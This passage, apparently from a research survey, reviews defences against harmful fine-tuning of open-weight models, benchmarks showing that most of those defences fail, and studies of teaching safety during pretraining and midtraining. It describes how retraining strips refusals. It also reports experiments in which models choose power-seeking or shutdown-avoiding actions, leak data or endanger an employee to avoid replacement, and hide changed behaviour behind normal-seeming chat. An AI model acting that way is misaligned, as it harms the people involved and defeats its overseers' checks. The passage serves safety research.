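Here $\ell_a$ is the attacker's loss on harmful examples and $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{A}$ is the collection of simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from it. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard still works on the examples in $D_{\text{TR}}$ after the attack. $L_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model useful on $D_{\text{retain}}$, a set of harmless text. It is the sum of the usual text-prediction loss and the squared distance between the model's internal representations and those of $\theta_0$. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

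Computing the exact gradient for the outer loop requires tracing how a small change in $\theta$ alters every step of the simulated attack, which is too computationally demanding for a large model. TAR approximates this gradient by treating the attacker's total change to the weights as fixed. It computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a lot. Models trained to maximise the attacker's own loss learned to make it explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. To guard against a model relearning hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximised the attacked model's uncertainty about each next token, which eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout its run. For refusals, they used a loss that is low when the attacked model favours a refusal over a harmful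 answer.

TAR did much better at withholding knowledge than at preserving refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally answers 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The TAR version averaged 35.2% across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, although its accuracy on general knowledge had dropped from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. In the refusal experiment, the attack success rate across five attacks averaged 63.9% for the TAR version and 72.5% for the standard model. This small improvement came with a large drop in the model's score on a conversation test, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

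### Disrupting the representations behind harmful answers

A second family of defences changes what happens inside the model while it produces a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from the observation that refusal training leaves harmful answers available to anyone who gets past the refusal. Their method compares the model's internal representation of a harmful text $x_s$ during training, $h_\theta(x_s)$, with its representation in the original model, $h_0(x_s)$. It minimises

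$$L_s=\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_0(x_s),h_\theta(x_s))\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so minimising the loss moves the new representation away from the one that used to produce the harmful answer. The model's output then tends to break down partway through. A second loss penalises any change in the representations of harmless text. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

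Circuit breakers work very well against hostile prompts and direct disturbance of the model's internal state. They cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of conversational ability. But none of those attacks retrained the weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues retrained a model with circuit breakers, its attack success rate rose to 84.8%, worse than the standard model's 72.5%. Neither of the method's two losses contains a term for what later training might do, so there was little reason to expect the method to resist it.

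RepNoise, a related method, pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise at every layer. Its developers reported that a model treated this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Outside testers later found this result fragile.

Disruption may be more useful against accidental drift. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned three models to suppress harmful answers and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B ended at 0.036 and the unpruned one at 0.300. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5-14B (0.083 against 0.204) and smallest for Qwen2.5-32B (0.153 against 0.224), which suggests that pruning may protect larger models less.

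### Making harmful retraining damage the model

The third family accepts that an attacker may succeed in changing the model and tries to make the result useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their version SEAM. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ changes the harmless loss by approximately

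$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b=-\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a,g_b).$$

SEAM trains the model to make the cosine between the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses negative, so that each training step towards harmful answers also makes the model less capable. Suppose, for illustration, that both gradients have length 1, the step size is 0.1 and the cosine is −0.5. The harmless loss then rises by about 0.05 per step. With a cosine of +0.5, it would fall by the same amount, and the attacker's training would improve the model's general ability. One further term raises the loss on harmful examples, so that an attack takes more steps, and another trains the model to refuse.

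SEAM tries to tie a model's refusals to its general ability, so that retraining the model to stop refusing also makes it less capable. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, applying SEAM lowered average general ability only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. They then retrained the defended and undefended models on categories of harm that SEAM had not covered. After the strongest attack, the undefended model scored 77.5% for harmfulness and 48.9% for ability, while the SEAM model scored 0.0% and 26.6%. A mild attack was more successful against SEAM. It left the model's ability almost intact and its harmfulness score at 11.7%, slightly above the threshold Wang and colleagues set for calling a model compromised, though the undefended model reached 27.1%.

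A more basic limit is that the coupling applies to only one route. The model loses competence if someone follows the harmful gradient, but not necessarily if they remove its refusals another way. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks designed to get around the defence. They left attacks that pursue a specific harmful skill while protecting the model's general ability for future work. Some changes to a model involve no gradient at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that both TAR and self-destructing safeguards leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, where other kinds of modification can still reach it.

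### Why early results looked better than they were

Papers that propose defences often report that they resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues put the best result that outside testers have confirmed at several hundred training steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the gap is still large, mostly because of how researchers ran the tests.

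Qi and colleagues re-tested the released TAR and RepNoise models, using only the kinds of attack each was meant to withstand, and found that chance affected the results. The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every repeat gave the same result. When they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs at some settings made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR that had originally recovered little or only part of the biosecurity knowledge. For each attack, the most successful of five runs exceeded 60% accuracy.

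The average result across retraining runs can understate the risk, because an attacker can keep the best run and discard the others. If a single attempt has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. A defence that usually works may therefore offer little protection against someone willing to try several times.

Other small differences also affected the results. Attacks were more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a standard training library instead of the defence developers' own code, or when they made modest changes to the training set-up. An early TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the usual test format but over 45% when the testers used its normal chat format and read its full answers, so it had kept more of the knowledge than the first score suggested.

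TAR's developers independently released a second version, which closed that gap. However, it often answered elementary biology questions with nonsense, and its accuracy on school maths problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. The training had evidently weakened another safety property too, since the model complied with more ordinary harmful requests than the original did (32.2% against 22.2% on one benchmark).

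### TamperBench: searching for the worst case

A fairer comparison would test every model against the same attacks, with each attack carefully tuned to succeed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, made such a comparison. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Each model underwent nine kinds of modification: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful retraining, and one that disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights. An automated search ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and modification, or 7,560 trials in total.

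The search kept the most harmful result that had lost no more than 10% of the unmodified model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search could select models that comply with every request but have lost much of their knowledge. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

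Every model's worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and even fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness with little loss of ability. Someone can therefore remove most of these models' refusals and keep at least nine tenths of their measured ability, so most of that ability does not depend on the refusals. A high final score does not always mean the model changed a lot, because Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before anyone modified it.

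The published defences achieved little. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. A defence called CRL, which extends circuit breakers, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after harmful retraining the models with and without it both averaged 0.85. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving ability. The February abstract named a defence called Triplet as a leading one, but the later conference version does not include that claim.

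Defences did better against a weaker attack, a short training run on mostly harmless data. One defence, Booster, looks for weights from which harmful training makes little progress. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. It reduced the Llama-3-8B base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and it failed on both models against the full-strength attack. These methods may still be useful to a developer whose main worry is careless customers with a few bad examples in their data.

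TamperBench has three limits. Its main sweep covers only models with up to eight billion parameters, though early tests of larger models are no more encouraging. After one kind of harmful retraining, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than the eight-billion-parameter models in the same families. The benchmark also covers only refusals, so it doesn't test the alternative of filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Finally, it measures the worst case, so it shows what a determined person can achieve but gives little information about how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong.

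Developers should still test the worst case before publishing a model's weights, because published weights can't be recalled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing against the full range of changes later users could make, and concludes that current safeguards typically fail across that range. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release.

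### Measuring throughout retraining

TamperBench compares models before and after modification, which misses how long a safeguard lasted. A model that holds out for 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They multiply its safety $S(t)$ by its general capability $C(t)$ at each point and add up the results over the run:

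$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

They call this the tamper resistance integral. Their published scores imply that the length of the run, $T$, counts as 1. Suppose two models have a constant capability of 0.6, and a safety of 0.75 until the safeguard fails and 0.3 afterwards. If the first model's safeguard fails after 400 of 500 steps, the model scores $0.6\times(0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.3)=0.396$. If the second model's safeguard fails after 50 steps, the model scores 0.207. A retention ratio measured only at the end would be the same for both.

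Dahlgren and Muhamed applied this to hazardous knowledge, so $S$ is the error rate on biosecurity questions and the results don't directly concern refusals. They found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, which is another reason not to rely on a single measurement. Among 11 models, the TAR version of Llama-3-8B came last, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give an error rate of 0.75, so 0.917 suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer. Similarly, the TAR model tested by Hossain and colleagues left out the requested answer letter in 22% of its responses.

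The integral also has a weakness, because a model can score well on it without any safeguard. Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, got the top score of 0.358. It may have known less about dangerous biology or more about everything else. The best defended model scored 0.321 and an undefended relative scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much when each test used 100 questions.

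Step counts are also not a fully objective measure of resistance to retraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that two sets of weights can compute exactly the same function yet relearn a removed ability at different speeds. A slow recovery in one test may therefore reflect the developer's particular weights, which an attacker can replace with others that compute the same function.

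### The price of removing a safeguard

An attacker cares less about the number of training steps than about money and effort. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it's unclear whether finding suitable training data is a serious obstacle. The forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats resistance purely as a cost to the attacker. Raising that cost above the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch isn't useful, and training from scratch is getting cheaper.

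The essay estimates that the strongest safeguard so far, which relies on filtered training data, costs about $200 to undo in a model with seven billion parameters. For the cost of undoing a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years, it would have to be about $27,000 today, assuming that only hardware improves and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. If better algorithms raise that yearly factor to 4.2, as the essay extrapolates from recent trends, the cost would have to be over $700,000 today.

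Larger models might be more expensive to attack because each training step takes more computation, but they also learn from fewer examples, which could cancel the advantage. If the price of an attack grows as $N^k$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, then going from seven to seventy billion parameters multiplies it by $10^k$. Raising the price from $200 to $27,000 would require $k$ to be about 2.1, which is faster growth than the square of the model's size. The essay reports finding no published measurements of $k$ for any safeguard.

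## Safety and values taught during pretraining and midtraining

Defences such as TAR and SEAM start with a finished model and are meant to protect what it learned in post-training. Another approach is to teach safety much earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text, in the hope that it will last longer.

One argument for teaching safety and values during pretraining is that it supplies most of the text a model learns from and, on Ji and colleagues' account of elasticity, behaviour learned from more data lasts better. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose an "Outer Onion Hypothesis", on which later training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behaviour but can hardly reach those absorbed early in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Pretraining* that if a model already tends to behave well when post-training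 begins, later training has less to overturn. They add that such a model may also be less likely to pick up an unintended goal early in post-training and then feign good behaviour to protect it, though they did not test this.

These arguments apply equally to bad behaviour, so if they are right, whatever a model learns from harmful web text should also be hard to remove.

### How SafeLM learned safety from web text

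Maini and colleagues tested the idea by training SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on about 600 billion tokens of text they had first edited for safety. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and gave a short reason for each score. Two cheaper scorers, a seven-billion-parameter language model and a small text classifier, then rated the rest. Each page got the higher of their two scores, which catches more unsafe pages but also flags some harmless ones.

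Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add some context while keeping the facts. For example, it turned a catalogue entry for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. A further step turned those dialogues into educational articles on the moral issue they raised.

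Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning marker at about 5% of the positions in the unsafe text, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half that the marker is most likely to follow. Only part of this safeguard is in the weights, so anyone who runs a derivative of the model with ordinary software loses the benefit of the search.

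To see what lasted, they gave every version the same post-training, including examples of refusals, and then fine-tuned each one on harmless school maths problems. Before the maths training, all versions looked about equally safe, complying with few harmful requests. Afterwards, their safety differed a lot. The table shows the results as ingredients are added one at a time, along with the average score on nine tests of general ability, where reported.

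| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning markers and SafeBeam | about 8% | not reported |

The edited text alone roughly halved the attack success rate. Training only on the safest pages made it worse, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the model never having seen anything it should refuse. (Removing dangerous knowledge is a different aim, and this result doesn't count against it.)

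Ability did not fall on average, but these tests could easily miss a loss. A model this small scores 27% to 29% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Its maths score did fall, from 7.0% to 4.7%. Maini and colleagues say in their introduction that SafeLM has a modest problem with refusing more harmless requests, but they report no such problem in their results. The fine-tuning was harmless, so the experiment tests accidental drift rather than deliberate tampering.

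### Whether an earlier start helps

SafeLM had much more safety text than the model trained on raw web pages, and had it earlier, so its robustness could come from either difference. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the same materials and varied when they introduced them. They trained three models only on pages judged safe until they introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth model never got these materials.

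Including safety text from the start of pretraining worked best when the model used SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, introducing it 20% or 60% of the way through produced the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of following instructions). After maths fine-tuning, the best starting point was 20% to 60% according to the paper's summary, but 0% or 20% according to its detailed results. In either case, starting at 20% did about as well as starting immediately, despite using a fifth less safety text.

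So the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the earliest lessons always last longest, is probably wrong. The experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a later start always meant less safety text. With an earlier start, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations) consistently separated safe from harmful text more cleanly. This may be why an earlier start helped SafeBeam, which depends on the model recognising harmful text.

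### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

SafeLM's training was mostly about what to refuse. Tice and colleagues studied what a model learns about how AI systems behave. The web contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model that learns to predict this text may learn that AI assistants behave this way, and then do the same when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant.

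One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then midtrained on 50 billion. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. These showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model, and badly for the other. The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, a good one and a bad one that was more useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

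On questions whose situations also appeared in the synthetic documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. On 1,503 questions that Tice and colleagues kept out of the documents, training on the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while training on those about badly behaved AI made no difference.

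The models then went through the same post-training, first on about four billion tokens of demonstrations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. The gap narrowed from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25 after it, so roughly 70% of the advantage persisted, although the two measurements used different prompts.

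The good documents also worked when they were added late. A model trained on them throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in the final 1% of training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Like the results on SafeLM's starting point, this suggests that a property can persist without being there from the beginning. Adding the documents late is also much cheaper, since a developer can do it with an existing model. All the models trained on the good documents lost two to four percentage points of average ability.

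After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did, which does not fit the theory well. Tice and colleagues suggest that a clear picture of bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. This resembles the explanation for why SafeLM did worse when trained only on safe pages. They also found that examples of good behaviour didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning, which is an important part of how developers now train their leading models.

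### Teaching a model the reasons behind its rules

Documents can also affect what a model makes of its later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, published by Anthropic in May, start from the problem that examples of good behaviour rarely settle why it is good. A model can learn the examples perfectly and still extend them in a way nobody wanted. Their method is to train the model, before it sees any examples, on many documents that discuss its specification and the reasons for it. (A specification is also a public statement of policy, but here it supplies training text.)

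Their simplest demonstration used two specifications that endorsed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The fine-tuning data could not have caused the difference, because it was the same for both.

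*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) repeated this experiment on six models and got weaker results. If the documents change how a model interprets the cheese training, they should have a larger effect on a model that also gets that training than on one that doesn't. Of 12 comparisons, six clearly showed this difference, one showed it marginally, and five showed no detectable difference. In three of the models, the pro-American documents worked better without the cheese training than with it, so at least some of the effect came from the documents alone.

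Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification discussed why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single-turn conversations, unlike the test. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples that included the model's reasoning, without the midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

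The content of the specification mattered too. With a bare list of rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the original rules cut it to 2%.

Li and colleagues note that midtraining's advantage can shrink as fine-tuning grows. After fine-tuning on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without midtraining, so the test could no longer measure a difference. They say this may mean the method adds less when a developer does a lot of reasoning training.

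### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with this kind of training. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on the same quantity about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering and included no safety training.

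On Tice and colleagues' own two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the copy with good examples scored about the same as the one with bad examples. The copy with good examples did better on one of the other two, a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, and the copy with bad examples did better on the other. On tests where the model worked as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether it cheats, all three copies had about the same average score.

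The results don't cleanly show whether the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, as OpenAI says, or never extended to coding agents. Both midtrained copies also did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on any stories about AI alignment, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, may make the subject more salient to the model. The researchers don't treat the result as final, since other kinds of document, more documents or an earlier start might work better.

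The effect of midtraining can also fade under ordinary fine-tuning. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,500 documents that linked good decisions with concern for animal welfare, and compared it with a copy trained on questions and compassionate answers. The document-trained model scored 76.8% on a test of compassionate reasoning, and the other scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

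Nothing in the later examples argued against compassion. The two models converged partly because the second improved, for reasons Brazilek and Tidmarsh don't fully understand, but the first still lost about 25 points. The initial comparison was also uneven, since the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers. Encouragingly, animal-welfare documents made models more compassionate towards people than documents about urban density did, and this difference survived the later tuning.

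### The Charter and Coin experiments

The clearest evidence on what breaks a midtrained property comes from Baines and colleagues, who invented a world so that a model's existing knowledge would interfere as little as possible. In this world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk might follow the Charter, a set of rules that share work out fairly and never mention cost, or the Coin motive, which is to pick whichever crew leaves the most profit. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage needs. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties.

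The first of three training stages used synthetic memos, blog posts and similar documents about clerks who followed the Charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The second was standard instruction tuning. The third used 8,192 examples of assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. In one of these, a voyage needs three sailors for five days and a skill rating of at least 4. Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next crew, so "Kest" is the correct answer under either motive.

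The test used assignments where the motives led to different choices, and the Charter's choice cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, made the Charter's choice 90% of the time. A control model midtrained only on ordinary text did so 37% of the time. At this point midtraining had worked as its advocates hope, by settling which motive the model followed when the examples were consistent with either.

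Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones where the motives conflicted and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. A model trained on this mixture after the same midtraining made the Charter's choice 13% of the time. The control's rate also fell, to 5%. The documents' advantage had therefore shrunk from 53 percentage points to 8, about 15% of its original size. The table gives the same calculation for two smaller models.

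| Model | Charter tokens | Charter choices, no conflict (control) | Charter choices, 2% conflict (control) | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 50 million | 65% (22%) | 9% (8%) | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 190 million | 75% (43%) | 5% (10%) | below 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% (37%) | 13% (5%) | 0.15 |

Adding more documents about the Charter barely helped. With a billion tokens of them, more than five times the earlier amount, GLM-4.5-Air made the Charter's choice 17% of the time after the conflicting examples.

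A rough calculation with Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples are enough. Suppose midtraining sets the odds between two explanations of the examples, and each example $d_i$ in the fine-tuning data $D$ then multiplies those odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{Charter}\mid D)}{P(\text{Coin}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{Charter})}{P(\text{Coin})}\prod_i\frac{P(d_i\mid\text{Charter})}{P(d_i\mid\text{Coin})}.$$

The 8,028 ambiguous examples are equally likely under both motives, so they don't change the odds. If a conflicting example is nine times as likely under the Coin (profit) motive, seven of them overturn starting odds of a million to one against it. Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but a few conflicting examples can probably still outweigh a strong initial preference. The Coin motive fits all 8,192 examples and the Charter fits only 98% of them, so the model was arguably learning what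 the fine-tuning taught. This is still a problem for developers, whose real data may well contain a few hundred examples that reward the wrong thing.

Contradictory examples reduce the benefit of midtraining even when they are evenly split between the two sides. When 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous, most of that benefit disappeared for both motives.

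The reverse experiment had a different result in one case. GLM-4.5-Air made the profitable choice 92% of the time after training on documents about profit-seeking clerks, and 46% after 2% of its examples favoured the Charter. The control also fell, from 55% to 9%, so the documents gave a 37-point advantage both before and after. No Gemma model showed anything similar. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so it is hard to know whether the exception is meaningful.

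### What the model said and what it did

In conversation, the two Charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air were nearly indistinguishable. The one that had seen 164 conflicting examples knew the rules as well as the other and could recite them when asked how it would choose a crew. In questions about other workplaces, where a fairness policy pointed to one supplier and price to another, it favoured following the rule about as often as the other version did. The change in its behaviour showed only in the crew assignments, so a developer who checked the model by asking about its values would have approved it. Baines and colleagues cite a similar finding at Anthropic, where a model trained to seek rewards took destructive actions but looked normal in chat.

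The Charter also still had some influence on the assignments. As the price of the Charter's crew rose, the model kept choosing that crew if there were no conflicting examples, but abandoned it more often if there were. Knowing the rules was evidently not enough to make Gemma-3-27B apply them, since a reminder at test time to follow the Charter by name made no significant difference, whereas putting the full rules in the prompt did.

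Developers can't foresee every situation, so they need documents to teach rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. Baines and colleagues tested whether documents can do this, using the Charter's seven rules on choosing a crew. The documents discussed all seven, but the fine-tuning examples, which this time clearly favoured the Charter, depended on only five, leaving out the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers. Models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma-3-27B's from 26% to 37%.

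Even this effect relied largely on worked cases in the documents. About half the documents worked through a specific assignment, and the improvement shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases about the two missing rules with general descriptions. In a separate test on Gemma-3-12B, they removed the worked cases for every rule. After ambiguous examples, the full documents had raised the model's Charter choices from 22% to 65%, but descriptions alone raised them only to 37%.

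Reinforcement learning weakened the model's adherence to the Charter even though no training examples conflicted with it. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished version of Gemma-4-26B and rewarded it for correct answers to ambiguous assignments. When the model answered without reasoning first, the midtraining documents raised its Charter choices by only 8 points, and it learned to favor profit. When it could reason first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The reward was the same whichever motive led to the answer, so training did not favor following the Charter over simply comparing prices.

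### Why the results disagree

The kind of property can't be the main explanation for the disagreement, because the Charter result went from 90% to 13% when the fine-tuning changed but the property, model and documents did not. The kind of property may explain a smaller part, since a model's knowledge of its rules lasted much better than its tendency to act on them. SafeLM's refusals are also a more favourable case than a general motive, because the pretraining text contained direct examples of the tested behaviour.

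Conflict in the later data explains more, and what the rest of the data supports matters as much as the amount of conflict. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' email-agent experiment on Qwen2.5-32B and reversed 2% of the fine-tuning answers. Harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining and from 44% to 65% without it, so midtraining kept about 90% of its advantage, which fell from 38 points to 34. The other 98% of the examples supported the specification, whereas in the Charter experiment they were neutral, so the conflicting 2% determined the result. Even so, with 20% of the answers reversed, the midtrained model was as harmful as the model had been before any of this training.

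Properties also fade without any conflict, as compassion for animals did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they added documents to a model that had already had instruction tuning. That can't fully explain the difference, because in another of their experiments they started from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion. The quantity of documents may matter more. Even in the run where they introduced synthetic documents latest, Tice and colleagues used about 500 million synthetic tokens and updated all the model's weights, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about five million and trained only an adapter.

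OpenAI's results fit well with the idea that documents have less effect on tests that differ more from them, because the effect was visible on questions close to the documents and mostly absent from agentic work. Tice and colleagues also got their strongest results on two-option questions, and their models had practised the multiple-choice format in midtraining. Li and colleagues' email agent is the main counterexample, since neither the documents nor the conversations resembled the test. However, their model had fine-tuning that demonstrated the specification's values, and OpenAI's had none. The Li and OpenAI studies also differed in reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning need not erase what documents teach. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which improvements from documents about a written constitution lasted through later reinforcement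 learning.

Model size affects whether midtraining works at all. Gemma-3-4B did not follow the Charter at any quantity of documents Baines and colleagues tried, while larger models generally followed it more. Size had much less effect on how well the training persisted. In a second setting, they taught models eight rules of a fictional programming language, "Python 4", then fine-tuned them on 1,024 examples, mostly solutions using only four of the rules. After 40 million tokens of documents, models with 12, 31 and 110 billion parameters kept 22%, 53% and 26% of their advantage on the four missing rules, showing no consistent trend with size. Giving the largest model 200 million tokens raised its share to 67%. More documents therefore helped a great deal when later training left the rules out, although they had done almost nothing for the Charter once later examples contradicted it.

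## Dangerous knowledge left out or removed

A developer can also make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training text, so that it never acquires the knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, reports the view that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Undoing that fine-tuning restores the abilities almost at once, whereas a model that never learned virology has to be taught it.

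The natural measure of persistence is then how much teaching it takes. Let $\theta_n$ be the model's weights after retraining on $n$ tokens about the missing subject, and let $P$ be the score on a test of that subject. The retraining budget is

$$n^*=\min\{n : P(\theta_n)\ge P(\text{unfiltered model})\},$$

the smallest amount of text that brings the model level with one whose developer left nothing out. As with refusals, the figure that matters is the lowest one an attacker can achieve.

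### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training text

In the main experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are close to what a bioweapon maker would need but fairly harmless in themselves.

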